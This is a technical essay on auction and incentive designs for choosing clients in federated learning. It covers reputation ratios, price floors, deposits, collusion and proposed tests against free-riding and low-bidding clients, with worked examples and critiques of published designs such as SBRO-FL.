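The cut compares winners with one another, so it fails when most of them are cheating. If one operator registers four such newcomers, each bidding 0.1, they rank first with a total reputation of 2.0. A's ratio of 4.0 then exceeds the limit of 10/3.0 = 3.33, so the server rejects A. Each newcomer is due 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0. Because all four do equally bad work, each has a quarter share of the budget, 2.5, which is more than it is due, so no payment is cut. The server pays 8.0 in total for four copies of its own model. It could prevent this by also requiring a minimum absolute score for payment.

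Giving newcomers a lower starting reputation doesn't remove the problem, because a very low bid still produces a low ratio. Suppose E and F are free-riders with a true cost of 0.1 each and reputations of 0.1. Their ratios are 1.0, so they rank ahead of A and again push out B. Their low reputations limit their pay to 0.5 each but don't limit their influence on the model. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, FedAvg gives E and F two thirds of the weight in the new model.

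A minimum reputation for entry would exclude E and F whatever they bid. *A Truthful and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2023) sets such a minimum. The server first screens clients through several reputation checks, then runs a reverse auction among those that pass, using reinforcement learning to choose the set that creates the most value after costs. GPS-AFL has a similar cutoff of 0.7, but applies it only in phases when progress is slow.

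### What a copied model would score

The score of 0.05 for G was an assumption. The actual score of a client that returns the server's model unchanged would depend on how the server measures contribution. Nobody appears to have tested this auction with such a client, so the answer here is an inference.

If the server measures how much the returned model improves on the model it sent out, the copy scores exactly zero and G loses its whole fee. If it measures how good the returned model is, the copy may score almost as well as an honestly trained model. Late in training, the server's model might be right 90% of the time and A's retrained version 90.5%. G's share of the budget would then be 10 × 90/180.5 = 4.99, well above the 2.5 it is due, so G would receive its full fee.

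A leave-one-out score falls between these two. In the Shapley example, E's copy scored −3 because it held back a model that was still improving fast. This effect shrinks later in training. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) compared models trained with and without free-riders and found similar final accuracy, even when free-riders made up most of the group, though training was a little slower when they made up 90%. The copies also smooth out sudden jumps in the training error, so a copy could score above zero in a round when an honest client's update was bad.

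Honest clients' scores also shrink as the model stops improving. If A's update adds 0.2 points of accuracy and G's copy adds 0.1 by chance, G's nominal share is a third of the budget, and the cut doesn't reduce its 2.5. A server would be harder to fool if it added up scores over the whole task or gave more weight to the early rounds.

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores clients from their updates, without validation data, and flags any client whose score is much farther from the median than scores usually are. In tests where one of five clients was a free-rider, the method identified it with high accuracy in the middle and later stages of training, when validation scores are least informative. Because the method compares clients with the median, it should fail against the four newcomers above, who would be the typical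 clients.

### The test with 30 clients

Zhang, Wu and Pan tested their 2022 auction on 30 simulated clients. Half had clean data, and the simulation drew bids that tended to rise with data quality. On MNIST, both their auction and RRAFL hired only clients with clean data. Random selection hired 49% clean clients, and choosing the lowest bidders hired only 28%.

The final model's loss was 0.375 with the auction, 15% lower than with random choice (0.441) and 25% lower than with the lowest bidders (0.498). Random choice beat choosing the lowest bidders because the simulation made low bidders worse clients by design, so the test shows only that a good reputation record can correct for misleading prices.

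That correction depends on records that distinguish clean data from noisy data, which is difficult with some contribution scores. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 images among five clients and scrambled more labels for each successive client, from none for the first to all for the fifth. They scaled the clients' contribution scores to sum to 1. The table shows averages over ten runs with FedAvg.

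| Share of labels scrambled | Fast Shapley estimate | Similarity to the merged update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| 25% | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| 75% | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 0.189 | 0.173 |

The Shapley estimate was highest for the client with three quarters of its labels scrambled, and the differences between clients were no larger than the variation between runs. If a server used these scores as reputations, the client with random labels could rank ahead of the clean one by bidding about 7% less, so the auction would in effect choose by price. With the similarity score, the client with random labels would have to bid about 20% less. The similarity score hardly varied between runs, so a server could scale up the differences between clients to give them more weight.

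Rankings can also change with the way the server merges updates. When Pejo and colleagues replaced FedAvg with rules that resist poisoning, the Shapley estimate sometimes gave an attacker a higher score, because the new rule had already reduced the damage the attacker did. They also built attacks on the scores, in which a client that knew the server's test data and saw the other clients' updates could raise its own score or lower a rival's. Those are strong assumptions, but in an auction that pays by share, lowering a rival's score can cut the rival's pay as well as its reputation.

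### The price of truthfulness

Every client selected in the 30-client test was clean, so ranking by reputation alone could not have raised the clean share. Taking price into account therefore did not reduce quality by that measure, although a rule that ignored price might have chosen better clients from the clean half.

In this pool, a server that ranked by reputation alone and paid honest bids would hire A and B for 8.5. The truthful auction hires the same two for 10, so truthfulness costs 1.5, or 15% of the budget. A server that knew the costs could also hire F, for a total of 9.5. In practice, a server that ranked by reputation alone couldn't hire A and B for 8.5, because both would have reason to ask for more if only reputation affected their chances.

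The loss can be much larger in other pools. Singer proves that no truthful auction with a fixed budget can guarantee more than half the value a server could get if it knew every client's cost. With a budget of 10 and two equally good clients that each cost 5.1, the server can hire only one, say the first. If the first client's cost fell to 1, a server that knew this could hire both for 6.1. A truthful auction would still have to hire the first client and pay it at least 5.1, because it would have won with that bid. That leaves at most 4.9, which is too little to hire the second.

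When sellers differ in value, Singer's adjusted proportional-share rule guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible total value. The unadjusted rule has no such guarantee. Suppose the budget is 10, one client has a perfect reputation of 1 and costs 10, and another has a reputation of 0.01 and costs 0.05. The second client ranks first because its cost per unit of reputation is 5, against 10 for the first. Selecting it lowers the limit on the first client's cost to 9.9, so the server rejects the first client and gets a total reputation of only 0.01. This problem matters little when every client's cost is a small part of the budget, as in an auction among thousands of phones.

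### Clients that arrive during training

The 2022 auction requires all bids before training starts, while the online version by Zhang and colleagues lets clients join in any round and stay until the end.

Zhang and colleagues divide the clients into two groups by a scrambled version of their identity number. The opening round uses the ordinary auction. After that, the bids in each group set the price for the other group. A client's bid can't affect its own price, so the client has no reason to misstate its cost. Rejecting the first arrivals and using their bids as a sample would also set prices, but it would give clients a reason to arrive late, and the task might never start if enough of them did.

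Suppose the server can spend 10 per round, nobody was hired in the last round, and the clients are split into two groups, A, C and E in one and B, D and F in the other. The server uses each group's bids and a sample budget of 5 to set a price for the other group. The bids from B, D and F give a price of 5/0.9 = 5.56 per unit of reputation for A, C and E, whose own bids give a price of 5.0 for B, D and F. The server therefore hires A for 5.56 and B for 4.5. It doesn't hire C, which asks 6.0 per unit, more than its group's price of 5.56.

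In earlier rounds, a new client's payment covers all remaining rounds. If the price for its group rises later, the server tops up its pay so that arriving early doesn't cost it money. The top-ups stop when the group has used up its half of the budget, so Zhang and colleagues claim truthfulness only with a sufficient budget. Their proof also assumes that clients are independent and can't collude, which matters more here because a client's price comes from fewer bids.

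### Adding quality and subtracting price

A server can also score a client by subtracting its price from the value of what it offers. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, use

$$S(q,p) = s(q) - p,$$

where $q$ lists the resources that the client offers, such as data, bandwidth and computing power, $s(q)$ is the value that the server places on them, and $p$ is the price the client asks. The server announces the formula, hires the $K$ clients with the highest scores and pays them what they asked.

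Each client first chooses the quality $q$ that maximises $s(q) - c(q)$, where $s(q)$ is the value the server places on that quality and $c(q)$ is the client's cost, and then adds a margin to the price. Suppose $s(q) = 2\sqrt{q}$ and $c(q) = \theta q$, so a lower $\theta$ means a more efficient client. The best quality is then $1/\theta^2$. A client with $\theta = 1$ offers a quality of 1 at a cost of 1.0, while one with $\theta = 2$ offers 0.25 at a cost of 0.5. The less efficient client can ask a lower price, but before margins it scores 0.5 against the other's 1.0, so the formula rewards efficiency even when the efficient client bids higher.

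Scoring clients on what they offer works only if they deliver it. Zeng and colleagues assume that they do, and suggest blacklisting those that don't. In their worked example, five clients offer different amounts of data and bandwidth, and the one asking the lowest price, 0.10, loses because it offers little. If it had claimed the maximum of both, it would have scored 0.4 and come first, ahead of an honest client at 0.3. Their proof that clients can't gain from false claims covers only clients that understate their quality, which lowers their scores, and not clients that exaggerate it.

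Under that assumption, FMore trained models faster than random selection. With 100 simulated clients and 20 hired per round, it needed about half as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. On a cluster of 31 real machines, it reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 8 rounds and 428 seconds, against almost 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds for random selection. When each client has very little data, always hiring the same top clients can make the model fit their data too closely. FMore therefore has a variant in which the server goes down the ranking and accepts each client with a set probability. A low probability gives more varied data but slower learning.

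Replacing declared quality with reputation allows a direct comparison with the ratio rule. If the server values a perfect record at 10, client $i$ scores $10R_i - b_i$. A, B and C score 6.0, 4.5 and 3.2. A free-rider with a reputation of 0.1 and a bid of 0.1 scores 0.9, whereas it ranked first under the ratio rule. Subtraction limits how much a client can gain from a low bid, since bids can't go below zero. Newcomer G, with a reputation of 0.5, still scores 4.9 and beats B.

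The drawback of subtracting is that the server has to put a price on reputation. If it values a perfect record at only 5, A scores 1.0 and G scores 2.4, so the free-rider outranks the best client. The ratio rule needs no such price, which makes it convenient when the server can't estimate what a good update is worth. Otherwise, the server has good reason to subtract, especially if it can't exclude clients with poor records.

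### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs ask clients to report more than a cost, so clients have more they can misreport. In the privacy market of Sun and colleagues, a client's cost is $v\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the value it places on its privacy and $\varepsilon$ measures how much privacy it gives up. A client with $v = 2$ that sells $\varepsilon = 1.5$ has a cost of 3.0. If it secretly adds more noise to its update, so that it gives up only 0.5, its cost is 1.0 and it keeps the difference. Sun and colleagues therefore require that clients gain nothing by misreporting either number. This requirement covers only what clients report, so the server must still check the noise they add. Madabushi and colleagues try to do this by looking for clients that add more than the server allows.

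In the vehicle auction of Tan and colleagues, clients report their data counts as well as their energy costs, and the truthfulness proof fails for the counts. The proof assumes that a false report can't change a client's gain unless it changes who wins, but an exaggerated count can raise the payment even when the same clients win. Reputation in the 2022 auction has an advantage here because the server calculates it from past work instead of relying on the client's report.

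## Price floors, restricted bids and deposits

Clients need rounds of work to build a reputation, and one with a bad record can often return under a new name. The server can also use protections that don't depend on a client's past, such as limiting how low clients may bid or requiring a deposit that a client loses if it fails to deliver.

### A price floor with a lottery

The lowball lottery auction of Lopomo and colleagues adds a price floor to an ordinary critical-payment auction for a single job. It works like this:

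1. The buyer announces the floor and, if it wants one, a ceiling.
2. Sellers send sealed bids within those limits.
3. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.
4. If several sellers bid the floor, the buyer draws one of them at random and pays it the floor price.

A seller whose cost is above the floor does best to bid its cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. If it bid the floor instead, it would sometimes win the job at a loss. A seller whose cost is below the floor should bid the floor, because it profits whenever it wins and a higher bid would only reduce its chances of winning.

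In the main example there are two sellers, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller of cost $c$ is worth $4c - 2c^2$ to the buyer. With a floor of $p$, the buyer's expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{p^3(1-p)}{3}.$$

The table compares the best floor with the two extremes, a floor of 0 (an ordinary auction) and a floor of 1 (a random draw).

| Floor | Average price | Average value of the work | Buyer's gain | Winner's profit |
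|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The best floor costs the buyer 0.14 more on average and brings work worth 0.18 more. Sellers gain too, so a buyer that also cared about their profits would set a higher floor.

In this example, the buyer's net gain from a seller, after cost and information rent, is $2c - 2c^2$. Raising the floor helps as long as a seller at the floor brings a larger net gain than the average cheaper seller. The two gains are equal, at 0.375, when the floor is 0.75, so the buyer should stop there.

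The best price floor doesn't depend on the number of bidders. With that floor, extra bidders always help the buyer, whereas in an ordinary auction having many bidders can hurt the buyer. The proof requires the net gain to have a single peak as cost rises, so the quality problem must lie among the sellers with the lowest costs.

Lopomo and colleagues also estimated that, for Italian road contracts, the best floor would have raised the buyer's gain by around 2.5% compared with a lowest-price auction if the link between a firm's cost and its quality were about half strength, and by 15% at full strength. They assumed a very simple relation between value, delays and overruns, and they present the figures to illustrate the method rather than as policy advice.

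A buyer can also combine a floor with pay-as-bid, but must then set the minimum bid higher because sellers add margins to their costs. The right minimum also changes with the number of bidders, so it is harder to choose.

### The floor applied to the pool of six

Suppose the server hires one client from the pool of six. Without a floor, F wins and receives E's bid of 1.5. With a floor of 4.0, D, E and F must all bid 4.0, which is also A's cost, so the four clients tie. The server then pays 4.0 and hires the reliable A one time in four.

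If a perfect client is worth 10 to the server, hiring F for 1.5 brings in work worth 1.0, a loss of 0.5. The lottery brings in work worth 3.75 on average for 4.0, a loss of 0.25. A floor of 4.8 would put all six clients in the draw and turn the loss into a gain of 0.53. A floor stops the auction from favouring the cheapest clients, but it doesn't identify the best one. A server with trustworthy reputation records could rank clients by price per unit of reputation, hire A every time for 5.0, and gain 5.0.

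The price floor can also increase the server's loss. If a perfect client is worth only 5, the floor of 4.0 raises the loss from 1.0 to about 2.1.

The floor looks better when the server hires several clients. Suppose the server can afford three and pays each the fourth-lowest bid. Without a floor, it hires D, E and F for 4.0 each. With a floor of 4.0, it picks three of the four tied clients at random and pays each 4.0. The total is 12.0 either way, but the floor gives A a 75% chance of being hired instead of none.

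A floor also makes free-riding more profitable. A free-rider with a cost of 0.1 earns 3.9 whenever the server draws it for a job. If one operator registers 20 such clients, A competes with 23 others and has about a 4% chance of getting the single job. Lopomo and colleagues take the number of bidders as given, so their results don't cover operators adding clients to exploit the floor. A server that uses a floor needs to verify identities at least as carefully as one that keeps reputations.

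Estache and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative, the third-price lottery, in which the buyer picks one of the two lowest bidders at random and pays it the third-lowest bid. Sellers still do best by bidding their costs. In the pool, the server would hire E or F for 2.4, which doesn't help because both have poor records.

### Closing off part of the price range

A price floor is unsuitable if quality varies most among the expensive sellers. Zhang's bid-restricted auction handles this case by allowing bids only within certain ranges. A seller whose cost falls in a gap between two ranges has to round up to the next permitted bid. Sellers in the same gap therefore tie, and the buyer chooses among them at random. Inside the permitted ranges, sellers compete on price as usual.

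The best choice of ranges depends on how the buyer's net gain changes with a seller's cost.

| Net gain as cost rises | Best rule for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Ordinary auction with a ceiling |
| Rises throughout | Random draw at one price |
| Rises, then falls | Floor and ceiling |
| Falls, then rises | A low range of bids, plus one high price |

Zhang's example of a buyer who wants a long-lasting machine belongs in the last row. With two sellers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the buyer should accept only bids from 0 to 0.346 or a bid of exactly 1. Its expected gain is 0.448, about 8% more than in an ordinary auction. A price floor would not improve on the ordinary auction here.

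The gap gives sellers a reason to under-bid, which the payment rule has to remove. Suppose both sellers have costs in the gap, and one of them has a cost of 0.5. If both bid 1, this seller wins half the time and earns 0.5 when it wins, for an expected profit of 0.25. If it bid 0.346 instead, it would win for certain, and a payment equal to the other bid would give it a profit of 0.5. Zhang's rule cuts the payment in this situation to 0.673, the midpoint between 0.346 and 1. Under-bidding would then earn the seller only 0.173, so it does better to bid 1.

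The result holds for a single job, with sellers whose costs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The net gain may rise and fall any finite number of times. The buyer must also know how value varies with cost across the whole price range. A federated server could estimate this by hiring some clients at random, but it would need many more scores to place several ranges correctly than to set one floor.

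### Rejecting low bids

Public buyers more often reject suspiciously low bids. Decarolis (2018) surveyed the rules in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* and found that Chile, Colombia, Switzerland and several other countries eliminate such bids automatically. Germany's federal procurement agency instead asks for an explanation when the lowest price is more than 20% below the next one. In the Italian lowest-price auctions in the study, engineers excluded the lowest bid about 10% of the time.

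Suppose a server turned the German trigger into an automatic rejection. In the pool, F's bid is 33% below E's, E's is 38% below D's, and D's is 40% below A's, so the server rejects all three. A's bid is only 11% below B's, so A wins. This apparently excellent result depends on D, E and F bidding honestly. If D raised its bid to 3.9, it would pass the test against A and win, making a profit of 1.5 under pay-as-bid.

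Automatic rejection also violates the first condition for a truthful auction, that lowering a bid never causes a client to lose its place. An efficient client with a new machine and good data may have to raise its bid to avoid rejection. Under the lowball lottery, the same client can bid the floor price and keep its chance of winning.

Screening by engineers, as in Turin, is harder to manipulate than a fixed formula, but it weakens price competition. In Decarolis's model, everyone bids the maximum price if the buyer is strict enough.

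### Rewarding the average bid

Other buyers use an average-bid rule like the one Turin abandoned. In its simplest form, the bid closest to the average wins, and the buyer pays that amount. The pool's honest bids average about 3.0, so D would win, but clients have no reason to bid honestly under this rule.

If all six clients bid 6.0, each has a one-in-six chance of winning. If D then cuts its bid to 5.0, the average drops only to 5.83, so D's bid is the furthest from the average and loses. No client can gain by changing only its own bid, so a common bid of 6.0 is an equilibrium. So is any other common bid from 4.8, the highest cost in the pool, up to the server's ceiling. The winner is random, and the server may pay much more than it would under a floor it set itself.

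Italy's version first discarded the highest and lowest 10% of bids and then took two averages. In Decarolis's model, the only equilibrium is for everyone to bid the maximum price. Actual bids were lower, but public buyers still got an average winning discount of only 14% of the maximum price in 892 average-bid auctions, against 31% in 338 lowest-price auctions. Decarolis estimates that the average-bid rule failed to choose the lowest bidder two thirds of the time and raised the average cost of doing the work by a sixth.

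The rule does reduce defaults, since a randomly chosen winner who is paid a high price has less reason to abandon the job. A price floor also leads to random winners and higher prices, but the buyer controls how high the price goes, and each seller has a best bid that doesn't depend on guessing what others will bid.

### Why deposits deter free-riders

A floor treats all cheap clients alike, while a deposit is more of a burden to clients that expect to fail the server's checks. Suppose a client has cost $c$, and the chance that the server fails its work is $f$. A client that fails gets no payment and loses its deposit $d$. At price $p$ its expected gain is

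$$(1-f)\,p - f d - c,$$

so the lowest price it would accept is

$$\frac{c + f d}{1-f}.$$

In a truthful auction, the client should bid this amount. The table compares A with a free-rider whose cost is 0.1. It assumes that A has a 5% chance of failing by mistake and shows three possible chances of catching the free-rider.

| Deposit | A's lowest price | Free-rider, caught 90% of the time | Free-rider, caught 50% | Free-rider, caught 20% |
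|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.21 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 4.24 | 5.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 46.00 | 5.20 | 1.38 |
| 25 | 5.53 | 226.00 | 25.20 | 6.38 |

The top row shows that withholding payment is not enough on its own, because the free-rider can still bid far below A. A small deposit puts A ahead if the server's check is good. But if the check catches only one free-rider in five, the deposit has to be about 21, more than twice the server's entire budget.

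A deposit deters poisoners only if they expect to lose more than the damage is worth to them. A poisoner whose backdoor passes the server's tests keeps the deposit.

### Why deposits exclude poor but honest clients

In the third row of the table, A has to deposit 5 to earn 4.47. A hospital can do that easily, but someone who rents out an old phone for extra income may not have the money to spare. A client's savings don't indicate whether its data is good. Deposits also penalise clients with unreliable connections. If A had a 20% chance of dropping out, a deposit of 5 would raise the lowest price it would accept to 6.25, even though it never cheats.

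The server could charge damages after a failure instead of requiring upfront deposits, but this favours clients that cannot pay the damages. Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2012) show in *Limited liability and mechanism design in procurement* that when costs are uncertain and a buyer can't fully observe firms' finances, any auction that gets firms to report honestly will select financially weaker ones more often. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying the full damages has less to lose, so it can bid lower.

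Raising damages can help a client that can't pay them win the auction, an effect that Ganuza and Gómez (2020) call the liability curse. Suppose two clients each have a 10% chance of failing. One has a cost of 4.0 and enough money to pay any damages. The other has a cost of 4.5 and only 2 in assets. With damages of 5, the first can bid as low as 4.5 without expecting a loss and the second 4.7, so the first wins. If the server doubles the damages to 10, the first client's lowest bid rises to 5.0. The second still can't lose more than 2, so its lowest bid stays at 4.7 and it wins, although it has the higher cost and can't pay for the harm it causes.

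A working paper by Ganuza examines minimum asset requirements and surety bonds as remedies. Under a surety bond, a third party guarantees the work. US law requires a bond for the full value of federal construction contracts, while Italian guarantees typically cover about 20%. A guarantor could put up the money for a poor but honest client, but would still need a track record to judge whether the client is reliable.

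A larger deposit doesn't always help the buyer either. *A model of auction contracts with liquidated damages* (Waehrer, 1995) studies auctions in which the auctioneer keeps the winner's deposit if the winner cancels the contract. If the two can renegotiate, a larger deposit generally makes no difference to the auctioneer. An auctioneer who has some bargaining power and learns something about the winner can even be worse off with a larger deposit.

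### Deposits in federated learning

Price floors appear to be rare or absent in federated auctions, although Lopomo and colleagues note that some Medicare and Japanese public auctions use them. Deposits are more common, particularly in designs that run on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. A program on the ledger can hold the deposit and release it according to fixed rules.

*Blockchain-based Optimized Client Selection and Privacy Preserved Framework for Federated Learning* (Qammar, Naouri and colleagues, 2023) combines an auction with a deposit. Registered clients submit bids along with the data, computing power and bandwidth they offer, and each pays a deposit. Clients that leave during training lose their deposits, and the others get theirs back at the end. Because the penalty applies only to leaving, a free-rider that stays until the end but returns useless updates also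 gets its deposit back.

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) requires a deposit for each update a client promises. The client loses the deposit if no update arrives, or if the file is missing or has the wrong format. The client gets the deposit back even if the update earns no reward. A free-rider that returned the server's model unchanged would therefore recover its deposit and lose only transaction fees, though it would earn nothing if the server's score measured improvement accurately. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that their deposits don't stop poisoning or guarantee fair rewards when one operator uses several identities.

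One simulation made up to half of its 50 clients fail in each round. Training still finished, and final accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. Because the failure rates were set by the researchers, the test can't show whether deposits make clients more reliable. Deposits also add to running costs. In a test with 200 clients and 12 rounds, reserving places and locking deposits accounted for about 38% of the computing charges on the ledger.

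Other designs take larger deposits, called stakes, and confiscate part of them for bad behaviour:

- In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), clients lose stake when cryptographic checks reject their updates, and those with less stake have less influence on the model. In a simulated run with five faulty clients, the honest clients' share of the total stake rose from 50% to 85%.
- *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) takes 30% of a participant's stake for a false proof that it added up the updates correctly, 20% for favouring particular contributors when combining the updates, and 10% for a failure that stops a round from finishing. These are faults that a computer can prove, and bad training data is not among them.
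- *DICE* (2026) locks up the money of validators, the participants who check other people's work, until they have completed enough further checks without the system catching them cheating. It may also destroy the money of those it catches.

*FedMark-FM* requires no deposit. It deducts risk penalties from each client's payment but never pays less than zero, so a client that cheats loses at most its fee. Its payment formula also subtracts 0.28 for each unit of cost a client declares. A client that understates its cost therefore raises its payment unless the server can verify the figure. The paper's stress test covers clients that exaggerate their costs up to tenfold, but not clients that understate them.

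### Floors and collusion

Everything so far assumes that clients bid independently. If they collude, a price floor can lower prices. Chassang and Ortner (2019), whose work Lopomo and colleagues summarise, found this in theory and in evidence from public auctions. One explanation is that a guaranteed minimum price attracts new suppliers, which makes a cartel harder to hold together. Estache and colleagues instead emphasise that a floor weakens the cartel's ability to punish members who break the agreement.

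Suppose four clients, each with a cost of 1, agree to bid 5 under pay-as-bid and take turns winning. Each earns 1 per round on average. If the chance of another round is always 80%, each expects to earn about 5 in total by keeping to the agreement. A client that bids slightly below 5 out of turn earns almost 4 at once, but the others then start a price war.

Without a floor, a client that undercuts the cartel earns 4 before the price war drives profits to zero. It would earn 5 by keeping to the agreement, so the cartel holds. With a floor of 3, each client still wins a quarter of the rounds at a profit of 2 during the price war. That is 0.5 per round, which adds up to another 2 over time. Cheating then earns 6, so the agreement breaks down and the price falls from 5 to 3.

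Estache and colleagues point out that a lottery can also protect a cartel, because a member that undercuts the others is no longer certain to win. The average-bid rule is even more vulnerable to collusion, because a group of firms can place several bids to pull the average towards a chosen member's price. Turin's collusion scandal involved 95 firms.

In a federated auction, the colluding clients may all belong to one operator, who has no partners to punish and no agreement to enforce. The effect that Chassang and Ortner describe would therefore not break up the scheme.

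## Testing a design against low bids

Reputation rankings, price floors and deposits all depend on assumptions, so anyone who chooses one of these designs still has to test it against bad clients that bid very low. Few published tests do this directly. Zhang, Wu and Pan gave low bidders worse data in their 30-client test, but they ran no version without misleading prices for comparison. Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested their design both with ordinary bids and with bids that made the worst clients the cheapest (*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection*, 2025).

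### How SBRO-FL chooses clients

The design, SBRO-FL (short for Shapley-Bid Reputation Optimized Federated Learning), is meant for federations of organisations. Each round works like this:

1. Clients send bids that reflect how good they think their data is.
2. The server turns each client's reputation into a score.
3. It marks down the scores of clients it hired recently, then hires the affordable group with the highest total score.
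4. The chosen clients train, and the server estimates what each contributed using the Shapley value.
5. It updates the reputations from these contributions and the bids, and pays each client what it bid.

Step 2 borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. In that theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. With reputation $R$ and reference point $R_0$, a score of this kind is

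$$z = \begin{cases} (R-R_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } R \ge R_0 \\ -\lambda\,(R_0-R)^{\beta} & \text{if } R < R_0, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. A client therefore loses more by falling below the reference point than it gains by rising the same distance above it.

Step 3 is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers. Here each answer $x_i$ is 1 if the server hires client $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $w_i$ is the client's score after the markdown, $b_i$ its bid and $B$ the budget, the server solves

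$$\max \sum_i x_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i b_i \le B.$$

Such a program tends to spend leftover money on cheap clients. If it uses plain reputations as scores in the pool of six, it hires A and B for 8.5 and then adds E or F with the remaining 1.5, because even a reputation of 0.1 raises the total score. The 2022 auction of Zhang, Wu and Pan hired only A and B. A minimum reputation would prevent the extra hire.

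Step 5 compares a client's share of the total contribution with its share of the total bids. For a client that helped the model, the gain in reputation, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, is

$$1 - e^{-\text{(share of contribution)}/\text{(share of bids)}}.$$

A client that makes a tenth of the contribution and accounts for a tenth of the bids gains 0.63 of the maximum. If it contributes the same amount but halves its share of the bids, it gains 0.86.

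### Three clean clients or seven bad ones

Fei and colleagues simulated 40 clients training for 300 rounds on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They changed between 60% and 90% of the labels held by 32 of the clients and left the other eight clean. The server had a budget of 45.

In the low-bid test, the worst clients bid 6 and the clean ones bid 14, so the server could hire three clean clients or seven of the worst for 42. The integer program chooses the clean group only if a clean client scores more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as much as one of the worst. If all clients start with the same reputation, the program chooses the cheapest ones first, and it switches to clean clients only if their scores rise far enough above the others.

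The misleading bids barely changed SBRO-FL's accuracy, which averaged 0.763 over the four datasets with ordinary bids and 0.762 with the misleading ones. Random choice fell from 0.692 to 0.653, probably because cheap clients fit more easily into the last part of the budget. An "oracle" that hired only clean clients reached 0.781, so with misleading bids SBRO-FL closed about 85% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

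### Two slips in the paper

The printed score formula omits the minus sign for clients below the reference point, both in its definition and in the step-by-step algorithm. With a reference point of 0.5 and the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices ($\alpha = \beta = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$), a client with a reputation of 0.9 scores 0.45. A client with a reputation of 0.1 should score −1.00, but the printed formula gives it 1.00, so it ranks first.

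The error is probably only in the text, because the algorithm shifts all the scores by the lowest one, which would have little purpose if no score could be negative. A server that preferred clients with the worst records could also hardly have come within two percentage points of the oracle. Anyone who builds the design from the printed formula should still restore the sign and check what the shift does. If it makes the lowest score zero, nearly every bad client gets a positive score and can again receive leftover money.

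The other slip understates the result. Fei and colleagues report a 1.92% improvement over hiring every client, but the improvement calculated from their averages is about 11.1 percentage points. The 1.92 figure matches the shortfall against the oracle (0.7812 − 0.7620 = 0.0192).

Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) published a journal version under the same title, with a new abstract that mentions neither low bids nor the 1.92%. The abstract reports an average gain of 10.3% over random selection, and more than 19% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These appear to be relative gains, since 0.763 is 10.3% more than 0.692 but only 7.1 percentage points higher.

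### How much the low-bid test proves

The test shows that contribution records can overcome misleading prices when the worst clients' work is very bad. The test can't show how clients would respond to the auction, because the researchers fixed every bid in advance and say they assume honest bidding. Under pay-as-bid, if all eight clean clients raised their bids from 14 to 15, the server could still afford three of them but would pay 45 instead of 42 for the same work.

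None of the comparison methods selected clients by low price either. A lowest-bid rule would have spent its budget on the worst clients, and its accuracy would have shown how much harm the low bids could do. Random selection is a weak substitute because prices affect only how many clients the server can afford.

Fei and colleagues also did not run an ablation, a test that removes one part of a design at a time. The good result may come entirely from the Shapley values, and the prospect-theory scores and the markdown for recent hiring may add little or even do harm.

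SBRO-FL's reputation update is a larger concern because it counts price twice. Suppose the server hires two clean clients at 14 and a noisy one at 6, and the noisy client contributes 43% as much as a clean one. Each client's share of the contribution then equals its share of the bids, so all three gain reputation at the same rate. Once their reputations are equal, the integer program treats them as equally reliable and favors the cheapest. A client whose labels are only moderately bad is more likely to benefit from this, so the test would not reveal the weakness if the worst clients contributed almost nothing.

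It also gives a useful client a reason to under-bid. Suppose the server hires two clients that contribute equally, one bidding 14 and the other 7. The first gains 0.53 of the maximum and the second 0.78. A designer could avoid this by leaving bids out of the reputation record and considering price only when choosing clients.

### The clients a fuller test needs

A more complete test would include the kinds of client in this table, each of which tries to profit in a different way.

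| Client | What it does in the simulation | Sign of a failed design |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | Does good work and tries many bids | Earns more by bidding something other than its cost |
| Cheap noisy client | Trains honestly on wrong labels and bids low | Takes places from clean clients |
| Free-rider | Returns the server's model and bids near zero | Makes a profit |
| Sleeper | Works well until it has a good record, then free-rides | Earns more over the whole job than an honest client |
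| Split identity | Registers one operator's data under several names | Earns more than it would under one name |
| Colluders | Agree on their bids or their updates | Earn more together than apart |

The tester should compare the design with lowest-bid, random and reputation-only selection, using the same clients and budget each time. Reputation-only selection picks the clients with the best records first, regardless of their bids. Comparing the design with it shows what the server gains by considering price, and comparing the design with lowest-bid selection shows what the server gains by considering reputation. An oracle that knows which clients are clean gives the upper limit on performance.

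Tests should also vary the link between price and quality. If the clean clients bid 6 and the worst bid 14, a design that guards against low bids may do worse than the lowest-bid rule, and the gap shows how much that safeguard hurts performance. A third version would show how the design behaves when prices carry no information about quality.

The next step is to remove parts of the design one at a time. *FedMark-FM* includes such a test on a fact-checking task. The full design hired no strategic clients, the paper's term for clients that copy, poison or split their contributions. Without its risk penalties, the design hired an average of three.

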